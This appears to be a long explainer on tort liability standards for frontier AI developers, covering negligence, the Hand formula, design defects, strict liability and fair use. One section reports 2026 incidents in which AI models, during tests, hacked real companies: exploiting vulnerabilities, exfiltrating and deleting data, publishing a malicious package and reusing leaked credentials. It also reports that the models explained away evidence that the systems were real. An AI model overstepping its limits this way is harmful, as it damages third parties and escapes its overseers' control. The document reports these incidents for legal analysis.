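# Multi-factor balancing tests and bright-line rules as liability standards for frontier AI developers

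## Rules, standards and the question of who pays for AI harm

When an AI system injures someone or destroys property, the victim may sue the company that built it. In the United States, such a suit falls mainly under tort law, which lets people harmed by careless or dangerous conduct claim compensation in civil court. Judges made most of this law case by case, and each state has its own closely related version, which its legislature can change by statute. Nearly all of it is older than modern AI, so courts and lawmakers now have to work out how to decide whether an AI developer owes a victim compensation.

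A court can decide who pays for AI harm after it happens, by weighing considerations such as how likely the harm was, how severe it was and what it would have cost to prevent. Or a legislature can settle the answer beforehand, for instance by making developers pay for any harm above a specified size, or by exempting those who followed a specified list of precautions. Legal theorists, who debated this choice long before it arose for AI, call the first approach a standard and the second a rule.

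The choice between rules and standards matters most for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) wrote of a handful of such companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Legislators who need a sharper definition often use a compute threshold, which is a set amount of training computation such as 10^26 operations.

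### How a tort claim runs

The ordinary tort claim is for negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. The plaintiff, the person suing, must show that the defendant owed a duty and breached it, that the breach caused an injury, and that courts award damages for that kind of injury. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* states these requirements in general terms, so they apply to a software company as they do to any other defendant.

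Duty is usually easy to establish. Everyone owes reasonable care to the people their activity foreseeably puts at risk, even without a contract, so a complete stranger to an AI company can sue it. Some defendants owe more. A doctor, for example, must meet the standard of care that prevails in the medical community. Breach is a failure to provide the care owed. To decide whether it occurred, a judge or jury asks whether a reasonably prudent person in the defendant's place would have taken a precaution that the defendant did not.

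To prove causation, a plaintiff must show that the harm would not have happened without the breach and that the link between them is close enough, which courts call proximate cause. Courts normally refuse damages for an injury that the defendant could not have foreseen. Both requirements are difficult for someone suing an AI developer to meet. If a thief uses a model to steal a bank password, the victim may never learn that a model was involved, let alone which one. The thief's own act may also break the chain of causation if the developer could not have foreseen it. Van der Merwe and colleagues think many courts will find such misuse foreseeable, since AI companies themselves warn of it. But they also call foreseeability "somewhat nebulous and pliable" and point out that states have already split over whether gun manufacturers are liable for shootings.

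The last element is damage. Bodily injury and property damage clearly qualify. Courts protect people less fully against emotional harm and purely financial loss, and a diffuse harm such as election interference hardly fits a private lawsuit. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes that courts widen the duty of care to cover economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. Whether courts accept this proposal could decide many AI cases before they consider how careful the developer was.

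Negligence is only one basis for a claim. Suppose a garden wall collapses. If a driver hit it, negligence law makes the driver pay only if the driving was careless. If a contractor's blasting next door brought it down, the contractor pays however many precautions the crew took. This is strict liability, which applies because courts class blasting as an abnormally dangerous activity that care cannot make safe enough. If a car hit the wall because its brakes were faulty, the wall's owner can sue the manufacturer under product liability.

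According to the Congressional Research Service, a product liability plaintiff generally has to prove that a commercial seller sold a product, that the product was defective when sold, and that the defect caused an injury. The plaintiff doesn't have to show that the seller was careless. Courts justify this partly on the ground that a business can bear or insure against the loss more easily than the injured person can. But product liability is only loosely "strict", and van der Merwe and colleagues describe it as a mixture that varies from state to state. For a design defect, a flaw in the product's plan and therefore in every copy, many courts weigh the product's risks against its usefulness, which brings back something like a reasonableness test.

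It is unclear how far either of the stricter doctrines applies to AI. Courts have been slow to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities. Most courts that had considered the question by 2024 seem to have held that software was not a product unless it came inside a physical object. In May 2025, however, a federal court in Florida let product liability claims go ahead against Character Technologies. Megan Garcia had sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability*, the court treated the company's language model as a product rather than a service. It did so early in the case, on a motion to dismiss, and other courts are free to disagree.

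### Rules, standards and multi-factor tests

The difference between a rule and a standard is usually illustrated with a speed limit. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) compares a limit of 65 miles per hour with a law requiring drivers to go "no faster than is reasonable". Under the limit, only the driver's speed matters, so a driver doing 66 on a dry, empty road at noon has broken the law and one doing 64 in thick fog has not. Under the reasonableness law, the verdicts could well be reversed, but only after somebody had examined the weather, the traffic and the state of the road.

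Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when they get their content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, and courts give a standard its content afterwards. Kaplow treats this as separate from how simple or complicated a law is. A ten-page table of speed limits for every vehicle, road and weather condition would still be a rule, while "drive safely" is a standard.

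A multi-factor test is a standard that lists considerations for a court to weigh together, none of which is necessary or sufficient by itself. Korobkin's example is *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California*, a case about contract clauses that excuse a service provider from its own negligence. The court named six characteristics that would count towards finding that such a clause offended public policy and was unenforceable, when it could have stated only the public policy standard. Lawyers therefore know which facts to look for, and when none of the six is present they can be fairly sure of the answer. Most cases have some of the six but not all, and because the court assigned no weights, the outcome is uncertain until a judge rules. Multi-factor tests fall between a bare reasonableness standard and a rule, closer to the reasonableness standard.

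A law can also move along this spectrum over time. A rule that a divorcing mother gets custody of the children unless she is addicted to drugs has only one exception, but that exception is vague because someone has to decide what counts as addiction. A speed limit softens in the same way if judges occasionally excuse a driver who was rushing a sick friend to hospital. If they excuse speeders often and unpredictably, the posted limit gives drivers little guidance.

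Precedent can make a standard more like a rule. Suppose the law requires landlords to provide "habitable" flats, and a court finds that a flat without heating falls short. If later courts treat that decision as settling the point, so that a flat without heating is uninhabitable whatever else is true of it, the standard now contains a rule. If they instead judge each unheated flat afresh, the law is still a standard, even if they always reach the same result. Enough binding decisions about damp, insects and running water could turn "habitable" into something close to a checklist. An AI developer's duty of "reasonable care" could develop in the same way if enough cases reached judgment, but most tort claims settle first, and settlements set no precedent.

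Negligence and strict liability both combine rules with standards. In a negligence case, when a driver breaks the speed limit and hits someone, courts treat the breach as strong and sometimes conclusive evidence of negligence. Keeping to the limit does not prove that the driver was careful, unless a legislature has said so. Strict liability often starts from a standard, because a court decides whether an activity is abnormally dangerous by weighing several factors. A statute can replace that weighing with a number, such as a compute threshold or a count of deaths, but the number settles only that element of the claim. A jury would still have to decide whether the developer's conduct caused the harm, and proximate cause is one of the most open-ended questions in tort law.

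### The break-ins of 2026

For some years, a developer's liability for what its own model did uninstructed was a hypothetical question. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues imagined two cases. In one, researchers ask a model under test to write a computer worm, which then escapes and damages millions of machines. In the other, a user tells a model to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts. Between July and September 2026, four frontier developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

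OpenAI was the first to disclose an incident, announcing on 21 July that its models had hacked Hugging Face, an online repository of AI technology. The company called this an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). The agent had reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability.

The cases at Anthropic began with an internet connection left open by mistake. Anthropic disclosed three on 30 July and later a fourth, which dated from January. In each, an outside partner had built a hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target, and the model's instructions wrongly stated that it had no internet access. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to the fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published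 a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security vendor's database.

Meta followed within a week. Pardesi, Sultan and Dey, reporting for Reuters, quoted its statement that a model had exploited a vulnerability in a third party's service after the testing company Irregular accidentally gave it internet access. Google followed on 18 September. In a test in May, its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies, one by trying password after password and the others by using login details it found in public repositories. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Irregular had designed the exercise around an invented company whose name, through human error, overlapped with a real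 internet domain.

These cases would differ considerably in court. Google said that Gemini had done no damage, and a company that has lost nothing has little to claim in negligence. Where there was a loss, the parties could argue about its cause. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, which suggests that whoever set them up was at fault. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. After a longer investigation it concluded that the models had also been at fault, because they explained away evidence that the systems were real and pursued the task recklessly. When its researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model's conduct barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. A victim suing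 the developer would cite those findings, while the developer would blame the misconfigured connection.

These tests were run without the safeguards that ship with Anthropic's products. The company thinks such conduct is unlikely in ordinary use, and it may well be right. But a developer whose agent breaks into someone's network from now on will have a harder time persuading a judge that it could not have foreseen the break-in.

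Precedents are scarce. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found it unsettled how careful developers have to be and how they should share responsibility with the customers who deploy their agents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks nonetheless argued that existing liability law would police AI better than new rules. Some members of Congress would rather change the law. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported on a bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, that would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking. A week later, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers,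 according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

### The hospital case

Hospitals are among the organisations most worried about AI agents. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, described a "standoff" between health systems and frontier developers over who would control the agents and be responsible for them (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*). He said that in most states, health care providers are liable when an AI tool they use goes wrong. Hospitals also fear that an agent might act outside their protected systems and expose patients' records.

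The legal tests can be compared on the same hypothetical facts. A frontier developer releases an AI agent without a monitoring safeguard that would have cost $3 million a year. The agent breaks into a hospital group's network and causes a $400 million loss. The hospital group sues, and each side calls an expert to estimate what difference the safeguard would have made. Both experts put the chance of such a loss at 1.0% a year with the safeguard. Without it, the hospital group's expert puts the chance at 2.5% a year and the developer's expert at 1.5%.

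### Three positions and three disputes

Proposals for handling cases like this one fall into roughly three groups. Some would have courts judge the developer by a multi-factor standard, mostly through negligence law. Ramakrishnan, for example, wants courts to adapt negligence step by step, including by borrowing a doctrine about malfunctions from product liability. Others favour strict liability once the model's power or the size of the harm passes a fixed threshold, so that the developer pays however careful it was. A 2025 Rhode Island bill, S0358, went some way in this direction. According to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), the developer of a covered model would have had to compensate injured non-users whenever a human who did what the model did would have been negligent or acting intentionally, even if the developer had taken considerable care. The third group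 prefers fixed compliance duties, often joined to a safe harbour that shields developers from liability if they meet listed conditions. California's SB 813 proposed such a shield for developers who complied with standards set by third parties.

The camps disagree about predictability, gaming and regulatory capture. The first dispute is whether a developer can know what the law requires of it before it releases a model. The second is which kind of test makes it easier to meet the letter of the law while defeating its purpose. The third is whether companies would find it easier to capture a legislature, an agency or the courts, shaping the rules that govern them, or the enforcement of those rules, in their own favour.

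## How tort law weighs factors: reasonable care, design defects and abnormal danger

The hospital group could sue the developer for negligence, for selling a badly designed product, or for carrying on an abnormally dangerous activity. Whichever claim the group chose, the court would probably weigh a list of factors. The lists that courts cite most come from the Restatements, in which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, summarises case law. A Restatement is not binding until a state's courts adopt it, and they can adopt only parts of it. The Institute regards its *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* as superseding the comparable parts of the second series, but courts are free to keep the older text and some have.

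### Reasonable care

Section 3 of the Third Restatement, reprinted in H2O's *Breach of Duty*, defines negligence as a failure to exercise reasonable care under all the circumstances. It lists three primary factors: the foreseeable likelihood that the conduct would cause harm, the foreseeable severity of that harm, and the burden of removing or reducing the risk. The word "primary" leaves room for other factors, and drafters of AI bills have borrowed the list and added to it.

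Jury instructions are often vaguer. New Mexico's standard instruction, NMOneSource's *Ordinary care*, contains no formula. It starts from the reasonably prudent person, calls for more care as the foreseeable danger grows, and requires jurors to consider all the surrounding circumstances.

The formula comes from Judge Learned Hand's 1947 opinion for the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*. In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* was moored at a Manhattan pier, carrying flour, with five more barges tied up outside her. Two men from a tug adjusted her lines, then cast off a rope that was in their way. The whole row broke loose in a strong wind and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller holed the *Anna C*. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but she sank because nobody knew she was leaking. The bargee, the man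 in charge of her, had gone ashore the evening before.

Hand had to decide whether the bargee's absence should reduce what the barge's owner could recover. He went through thirteen earlier decisions about unattended vessels, the oldest from 1843, and found no general rule in them. He thought there couldn't be one, because the owner's duty depended on three things that changed from case to case: the probability P that the barge would break away, the gravity L of the injury if she did, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is negligent if

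B < P × L

Hand qualified his algebra with "possibly" and put no numbers into it. He said the danger rises when a storm threatens or a harbour is crowded, and that the burden includes the bargee's loss of freedom, since a barge shouldn't be his prison. He ruled narrowly that, in a busy wartime harbour in the short days of January, the owner should have had a bargee aboard during the working hours of daylight. He left open whether one was needed at night. The owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking, so Hand first applied his formula against a party that was claiming damages.

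In the hospital case, B is the $3 million a year that the safeguard would have cost, and L is the $400 million loss. P should be the amount by which the safeguard would have lowered the probability of that loss, because that reduction is all the developer's $3 million would have bought.

| | Hospital group's expert | Developer's expert |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of the loss without the safeguard | 2.5% | 1.5% |
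| Yearly chance with the safeguard | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Reduction in risk | 1.5 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |
| Value of the reduction (× $400 million) | $6 million a year | $2 million a year |
| Cost of the safeguard | $3 million a year | $3 million a year |
| Breach? | Yes | No |

The safeguard breaks even if it lowers the yearly risk by 0.75 percentage points ($3 million divided by $400 million). The developer was in breach if the reduction would have been larger than that, meaning the yearly risk without the safeguard was above 1.75%. A jury that chose 2.0%, the midpoint between the experts' estimates, would value the safeguard at $4 million a year and find a breach.

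The loss should be multiplied only by the risk that the safeguard would have removed. A jury could easily multiply it by the whole risk instead, which gives $10 million on the hospital group's figures and $6 million on the developer's. The developer would then be negligent even if the jury believed the developer's expert, although at least $4 million of each total is expected loss that would have remained with the safeguard in place.

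It is harder to decide whose losses to count. Section 3 refers to the severity of any harm that may ensue, which isn't limited to harm to the person suing. If the same safeguard would have given a second hospital group the same protection, even the developer's expert would have to value it at $4 million, and the developer would be in breach on its own evidence. For a company whose agents run on thousands of networks, the number of potential victims the court counts could easily matter more than a percentage point of risk. The burden can also include costs to customers. A monitor that slows the agent down or wrongly interrupts it imposes costs on all of them, and the developer would want those added to the $3 million.

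The same percentages bear on causation. On the hospital group's figures, the safeguard would have prevented 1.5 out of every 2.5 such losses, or 60%, so it would probably have prevented this one. On the developer's figures, it would have prevented only a third of them. Suppose the true risk without the safeguard was 1.9%. The developer would then be in breach, but the safeguard would have prevented only about 47% of such losses, which falls short of the "more likely than not" standard that a civil plaintiff normally has to meet. The hospital group would need more specific evidence, such as logs, that the missing monitor would have flagged this particular break-in.

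### Custom, published standards and statutes

Few cases come with two exact percentages, so lawyers more often argue about what other firms were doing, what published standards recommended and what a statute required. Courts admit all of this evidence but treat each kind differently.

Industry custom is what firms in a trade ordinarily do. The leading case on it is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another of Hand's shipping opinions. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Norfolk to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Other tows had heard radio forecasts and sheltered behind the Delaware Breakwater. The two tugs' only radio sets were the crew's own, and they weren't working. Although only one line of coastal carriers supplied its tugs with radios, Hand held the tugs liable, since a good set cost little and protected the tow. He wrote that reasonable prudence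 is usually common prudence, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, and courts must ultimately decide what is required.

Lawyers cite *Hooper* to show that an entire industry can be negligent, though Hand didn't need to go that far. He found no custom about radios, since some tugs had them and others didn't, and held that when some owners had thought a device necessary, the court could at least say they were right. This narrower reasoning would help a plaintiff suing an AI developer. If one frontier developer monitors its agents and another doesn't, the first developer's monitoring is evidence that the precaution was available and that someone thought it worth paying for.

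Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, draw on *Hooper* to argue that voluntary AI standards already have legal force. Because American courts ask what was reasonable, not just what was common, a voluntary document such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) could count against a developer who ignored it. That seems right, but *Hooper* also lets courts find that a whole trade fell short of reasonable care, so a developer who followed the NIST framework fully could still lose.

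Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, collected 107 reported cases from a legal database in which a court discussed an industry standard in some depth. The cases involved products from ladders to cars. Courts almost never treated compliance with a standard as conclusive, and they rarely treated non-compliance as enough by itself. The sample is small and isn't random, and Hurwitz used ChatGPT to draft the survey chapters before revising them, so the article is a better guide to the kinds of argument that courts accept than to how often each one succeeds.

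The date of a safety standard affects what it can prove. In *Sappington v. Skyjack* (2008), a federal appeals court let the plaintiff use a standard published after the defendant had made its machine, because it helped show that a more stable design had been feasible. In *Fillingane v. Siemens* (2002), Mississippi's highest court held that a 1975 electrical standard could not by itself prove what the industry had known in 1974. So if monitoring of AI agents became a published standard next year, the hospital group could use it to show that the developer could have installed the safeguard, but would need other evidence that the developer should have known about the danger.

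Courts also consider whom a standard is meant for. Federal workplace safety rules bind employers, and several courts have refused to let plaintiffs use them against the manufacturer of the machine that hurt them. AI developers and the businesses that deploy their models will probably make the same argument, each saying that the guidance seems to be meant for the other. A company's internal rules are also relevant evidence, and frontier developers have published many of theirs. But a plaintiff who argues that a company took on a legal duty by announcing a safety policy generally has to show that the policy increased the risk or that somebody relied on it.

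Medicine is the main exception to *Hooper*, because courts largely let doctors' own practice define the care they owe. Hurwitz and Lu doubt that courts will treat AI engineers the same way. The engineers have no licensing system and no professional body that can bar them from practice, and their field is too young for its practices to reflect much experience.

A statute carries more weight than a trade's own standard. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, breaking a safety law can itself establish breach if the legislature meant the law to protect people like the plaintiff from the kind of harm that occurred. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), New York's highest court applied this to a law requiring lights on vehicles at night, so a jury no longer had to decide whether a prudent person might have travelled without them.

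Breaking a law supports a finding of negligence only if the violation is connected to the harm. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a man who practised medicine without a licence injured a patient, and the trial judge let the jury infer negligence from the missing licence. The appeal court disagreed, because the lack of a licence didn't show that he had treated her carelessly. Hurwitz and Lu suggest that a similar argument could arise over the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that developers who meet recognised standards comply with parts of the Act. A developer who ignored those standards but met comparable ones elsewhere might be in a position similar to that of a competent doctor without a licence. Courts can also excuse a violation, as New York's did in *Tedla v. Ellman* (1939) for pedestrians who walked on the wrong side of the road because the correct side was more dangerous.

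If a statute had required the $3 million monitoring safeguard, the hospital group could prove breach without arguing over percentages, although it would still have to prove causation. If the statute had only required developers to register their models, an unregistered developer could cite *Brown* in its defense.

Obeying a statute, such as a speed limit, is evidence of care but not a defence unless the legislature makes it one. Michigan's legislature came close to doing so for makers of drugs approved by the Food and Drug Administration. Federal law sometimes displaces state claims too, but courts are reluctant to infer this unless Congress was clear. Hurwitz and Lu suspect that many AI companies are asking for standards partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and think these companies will be disappointed unless a statute expressly provides that protection.

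### Design defects

If a court accepts that an AI model is a product, the hospital group can also claim that the developer designed it defectively. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey 2024) explains how the law of design defects came to resemble negligence. In 1965 the Second Restatement adopted strict liability for products that were more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. This test suited most cases at the time, which involved manufacturing defects such as a hairline crack that made a soft drink bottle explode, because consumers expect bottles not to explode. Over the following decades more plaintiffs claimed that the design itself was dangerous. Consumers often have no clear expectations about how safe a complicated machine could be, so courts turned to the risk-utility test, which weighs a product's risks against its usefulness. Most courts now use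 some version of it.

John Wade, a torts scholar, wrote the list that many of them started from. His 1973 article *On the Nature of Strict Tort Liability for Products* has seven factors:

- the product's usefulness to the user and to the public
- how likely it is to cause injury, and how serious the injury would probably be
- whether a safer substitute would meet the same need
- whether the manufacturer could remove the danger without making the product less useful or too expensive
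- whether users could avoid the danger by being careful
- whether users would be aware of the danger, from common knowledge or from warnings
- whether the manufacturer could spread the loss through its prices or through insurance

These factors include likelihood, severity and cost, so the $6 million and $2 million figures would be relevant again. Some of the other factors tend to favour the hospital group. It wasn't using the agent, so it couldn't have protected itself by using it carefully, although the developer might reply that the group's network should have been harder to enter. The last factor, which echoes one of the usual justifications for product liability, favours the hospital group however careful the developer was.

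Wade also wanted courts to assume that the manufacturer knew about the danger, and then to ask whether selling the product would have been reasonable. Under ordinary negligence, a developer can defend itself by proving that nobody could have foreseen an agent's dangerous behaviour. Wade's approach removes that defence, so the risk-utility test is stricter than negligence in this respect, even though the weighing looks much the same.

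In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), California's Supreme Court gave plaintiffs two ways to establish a design defect. The plaintiff, who was hurt while operating a high-lift loader, could show that the machine was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Or he could show that its design had caused his injury, and the manufacturer would then have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. For this comparison, the court listed the gravity and likelihood of the danger, the feasibility and cost of a safer design, and the drawbacks of a safer design for the product and its users.

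This shift in the burden of proof could decide the hospital case. Suppose the jury finds both experts equally believable and can't choose between 2.5% and 1.5%. In a negligence claim, the hospital group loses because it hasn't proved that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Under the second *Barker* route, the developer loses because it hasn't proved that leaving out the safeguard was justified. A court might think it fair to make developers produce the evidence because they usually know far more than their victims about how their models were built and tested.

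The Third Restatement's 1998 volume on products liability is less generous to plaintiffs. Under section 2(b), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. The plaintiff has to identify the alternative. The hospital group could easily do so by proposing the same agent with the monitoring safeguard switched on. It would be much harder for someone harmed by a behaviour that no one yet knows how to train out of a model. Sharkey calls the requirement especially demanding and notes that courts haven't widely adopted it.

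Courts also treat evidence about standards differently in these cases. Under section 4 of the same Restatement, a design that breaks a product safety law is defective with respect to the risks that law covers, while a design that complies may still be defective. In *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court refused to let a manufacturer tell the jury that its product complied with industry standards. It reasoned that compliance reflects the manufacturer's conduct and a standards body's opinion, while the jury must judge the product. In California, as Hurwitz and Lu report, a jury may consider industry custom when judging whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost, but the manufacturer can't use custom to argue that it was careful. A certificate of compliance could therefore help a developer in one state and be inadmissible in another.

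### Abnormally dangerous activities

Common-law strict liability is itself reached through a multi-factor test, because a court first has to decide whether the activity is abnormally dangerous. Section 520 of the Second Restatement lists six factors:

- whether there is a high degree of risk of some harm to people, land or property
- whether the harm is likely to be great
- whether reasonable care can't eliminate the risk
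- how far the activity is from being a matter of common usage
- whether it is inappropriate to the place where the defendant carries it on
- how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community

The uncertainty therefore moves from the defendant's conduct to the classification of its activity. Once courts have settled that blasting is abnormally dangerous, later blasters can treat strict liability as a rule, but someone must first litigate each new activity. Even for blasting, Maine's highest court had to decide the question, adopting sections 519 and 520 in *Dyer v. Maine Drilling* (also reprinted in H2O). The homeowners won only in part, because they still had to prove that the blasting had damaged their property.

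The Kansas Supreme Court's *City of Neodesha v. BP Corporation North America Inc* (2012) shows how open the weighing can be. Property owners sued BP over groundwater pollution from an oil refinery that had closed in 1970. State time limits barred claims about the refinery, so their strict liability claim covered only BP's clean-up work. The trial judge read the six factors to the jurors and told them that no single factor was decisive and that they could give each whatever weight they liked. The jury found for BP after a 17-week trial.

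The judge then decided that he should not have asked the jury. He believed Kansas already had a simple rule that anyone who pollutes water is strictly liable, because clean water is so important, and he gave judgment to the property owners. The Kansas Supreme Court reversed him and restored the verdict, holding that the six factors applied to water pollution as they did to any other activity.

Alaska's Supreme Court went the other way in 1978 (the opinion is on Justia). Thieves had broken into an explosives store near Anchorage and blown it up, damaging buildings for miles around. The Second Restatement replaced automatic liability for storing explosives with the six factors, and the court thought that weighing them would bring negligence back in. It kept the older rule, under which anyone who stores explosives pays for the damage the explosives cause. This is a rare case of judges considering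 both a rule and a factor test for the same activity and choosing the rule, which they could do because they already knew a great deal about explosives.

Judges can reach opposite conclusions from the same facts and the same six factors. In *Indiana Harbor Belt R.R. v. American Cyanamid Co.* (1987), a tank car leaked acrylonitrile, a toxic chemical, at a rail yard beside a residential part of metropolitan Chicago. Families had to evacuate, and the spill contaminated the local water supply. The trial court held that shipping the chemical through such an area was abnormally dangerous. It reasoned that even if a spill was unlikely, the harm could be serious because the chemical was so hazardous and so many people lived nearby.

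The appeals court reached the opposite conclusion in 1990. Judge Richard Posner, who wrote the opinion, focused on whether care could eliminate the risk. He thought it could, because leaks like this one come from badly maintained or badly inspected tank cars, and negligence law already penalises bad maintenance. He also doubted that shippers could realistically route dangerous cargo around every city. Sykes (2007) describes this as Posner's own interpretation of the section 520 factors, and adds that torts courses now routinely teach the opinion. The trial court had given most weight to how bad a spill would be, which the Restatement also allowed.

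In *New Meadows Holding Co. v. Washington Water Power Co.*, a Washington case about a natural gas explosion, Justice Pearson wrote separately to stress that a high risk and a grave potential harm are not enough, without the other factors, to make an activity abnormally dangerous.

In the hospital case, the third factor means that evidence supporting the negligence claim weakens the claim for strict liability. To prove negligence, the hospital group's expert has to testify that the safeguard works well, cutting the risk from 2.5% to 1.0%. But the better it works, the more this looks like a danger that reasonable care can control, which weakens the argument for strict liability. The developer's expert has the reverse difficulty. Testimony that the safeguard would have removed only a third of the risk helps to defeat the negligence claim, but it is also evidence that care can't make the agent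 safe. A lawyer arguing both claims, as most plaintiffs' lawyers would, would have to rely on the 1.0% risk that both experts agree would remain. That risk is worth $4 million a year. A developer that had bought the safeguard would normally pay none of that amount in negligence, but would pay all of it under strict liability.

Strict liability also extends only to the kind of harm that made the activity abnormally dangerous. If a court applied the doctrine to a model because it could break into computer networks, a person it defamed would still have to sue under ordinary defamation law.

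The Third Restatement has a shorter test. Under section 20, as Lewis & Clark Law School sets it out, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it isn't one of common usage. Location and value to the community are no longer separate factors. Judges have less to weigh, but the meanings of "highly significant" and "common usage" are still open to dispute, and anyone who wants courts to class frontier AI development as abnormally dangerous would have to satisfy both requirements. The hospital group would also have difficulty with the physical harm requirement, since much of its $400 million might be lost revenue.

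Shavell (2024) thinks that the common usage requirement is a mistake. He accepts that strict liability should be limited to dangerous activities, because it is generally better than negligence at controlling risk. But he sees no good reason to exempt a dangerous activity because many people do it, and the requirement lets hunting, construction and the transmission of natural gas escape strict liability however much harm they cause. He also thinks its legal pedigree is poor, since the first Restatement's drafters appear to have invented it. If courts keep the requirement, its effect on frontier AI will depend heavily on whether they describe the activity as training models, which very few companies do, or using them, which a great many people and businesses do.

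## What fair use and proportionality offer as templates

Courts also weigh factors outside tort law, and their experience can inform a test for AI developers. The obvious models are fair use and proportionality. Fair use, in American copyright law, allows some copying without the copyright owner's consent, and since 2025 judges have applied it to companies that trained AI systems on other people's work. Proportionality, which grew out of German public law, is the test courts in Europe, Canada and many other places use to decide whether a government has restricted someone's rights too far.

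### The four factors

Section 107 of the Copyright Act, as printed in govinfo's *Limitations on exclusive rights*, begins with examples of uses that may be fair, such as criticism, news reporting, teaching and research. It then lists four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
- the nature of the copyrighted work
- how much of the work the user took, and how substantial that part was
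- the effect on the potential market for the work, or on its value

The section requires courts to consider all four factors but assigns them no weights, and the phrase "shall include" lets judges add others. Wiki Law School's *Fair Use and Other Exemptions from the Exclusive Rights* quotes the explanation that fair use is "an equitable rule of reason", so no general definition is possible.

The Supreme Court has explained how to combine the factors mainly in three cases. *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994) concerned 2 Live Crew's rap parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman". An appeals court had presumed the parody unfair because the group sold it for profit. The Supreme Court rejected that presumption, writing that the task was "not to be simplified with bright-line rules". It told judges to weigh all four factors together in light of copyright's purposes. It also made the first factor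 more important. A use is transformative if it adds something new, with a further purpose or different character, and the more transformative it is, the less its commercial nature counts against it.

In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), Google had copied about 11,500 lines of code from the Java programming platform for its Android phones. A jury found this fair, an appeals court disagreed, and the Supreme Court sided with Google almost eleven years after Oracle sued. The justices started with the second factor, because the copied lines were functional and far from the creative core of copyright. They also held that juries can settle disputed facts but judges ultimately decide whether those facts amount to fair use.

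*Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023) limited what counts as transformative. Lynn Goldsmith had photographed the musician Prince, and Warhol made a series of portraits from her picture. After Prince died, the foundation licensed one of them to a magazine for $10,000. The Court considered only that licence, and only under the first factor. A photograph of Prince and a portrait based on it serve much the same purpose in a magazine article about him, so the new meaning Warhol had added wasn't enough to make that factor favour fair use.

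### Two judges in one district

The first rulings on training generative AI came from California two years later. In the Northern District of California's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), three authors sued over Anthropic's use of their books. On 23 June, Judge William Alsup weighed the factors separately for training the Claude models on the books and for keeping copies in a permanent central library. According to his *Order on Fair Use*, Anthropic downloaded at least five million copies from one pirate site and at least two million from another, knowing that they were pirated.

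Alsup found the training exceedingly transformative and therefore fair. The plaintiffs argued that models trained on their books would flood the market with competing ones. He compared this to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well produces more competing works, and thought copyright law wasn't meant to prevent such competition. But he found that every factor weighed against Anthropic on the pirated library copies, which exposed the company to damages on millions of files. It settled in August 2025 for around $1.5 billion, according to Hogan Lovells' *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC*. The settlement covers only the pirated works.

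Two days after Alsup's ruling, his colleague Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which thirteen authors sued over the training of Meta's Llama models. Chhabria also found the training highly transformative and ruled for the company, but he thought Alsup had brushed aside the most important factor, market harm, by comparing training to teaching children to write. He objected that a child who learns to write doesn't enable other people to produce endless competing books with almost no effort.

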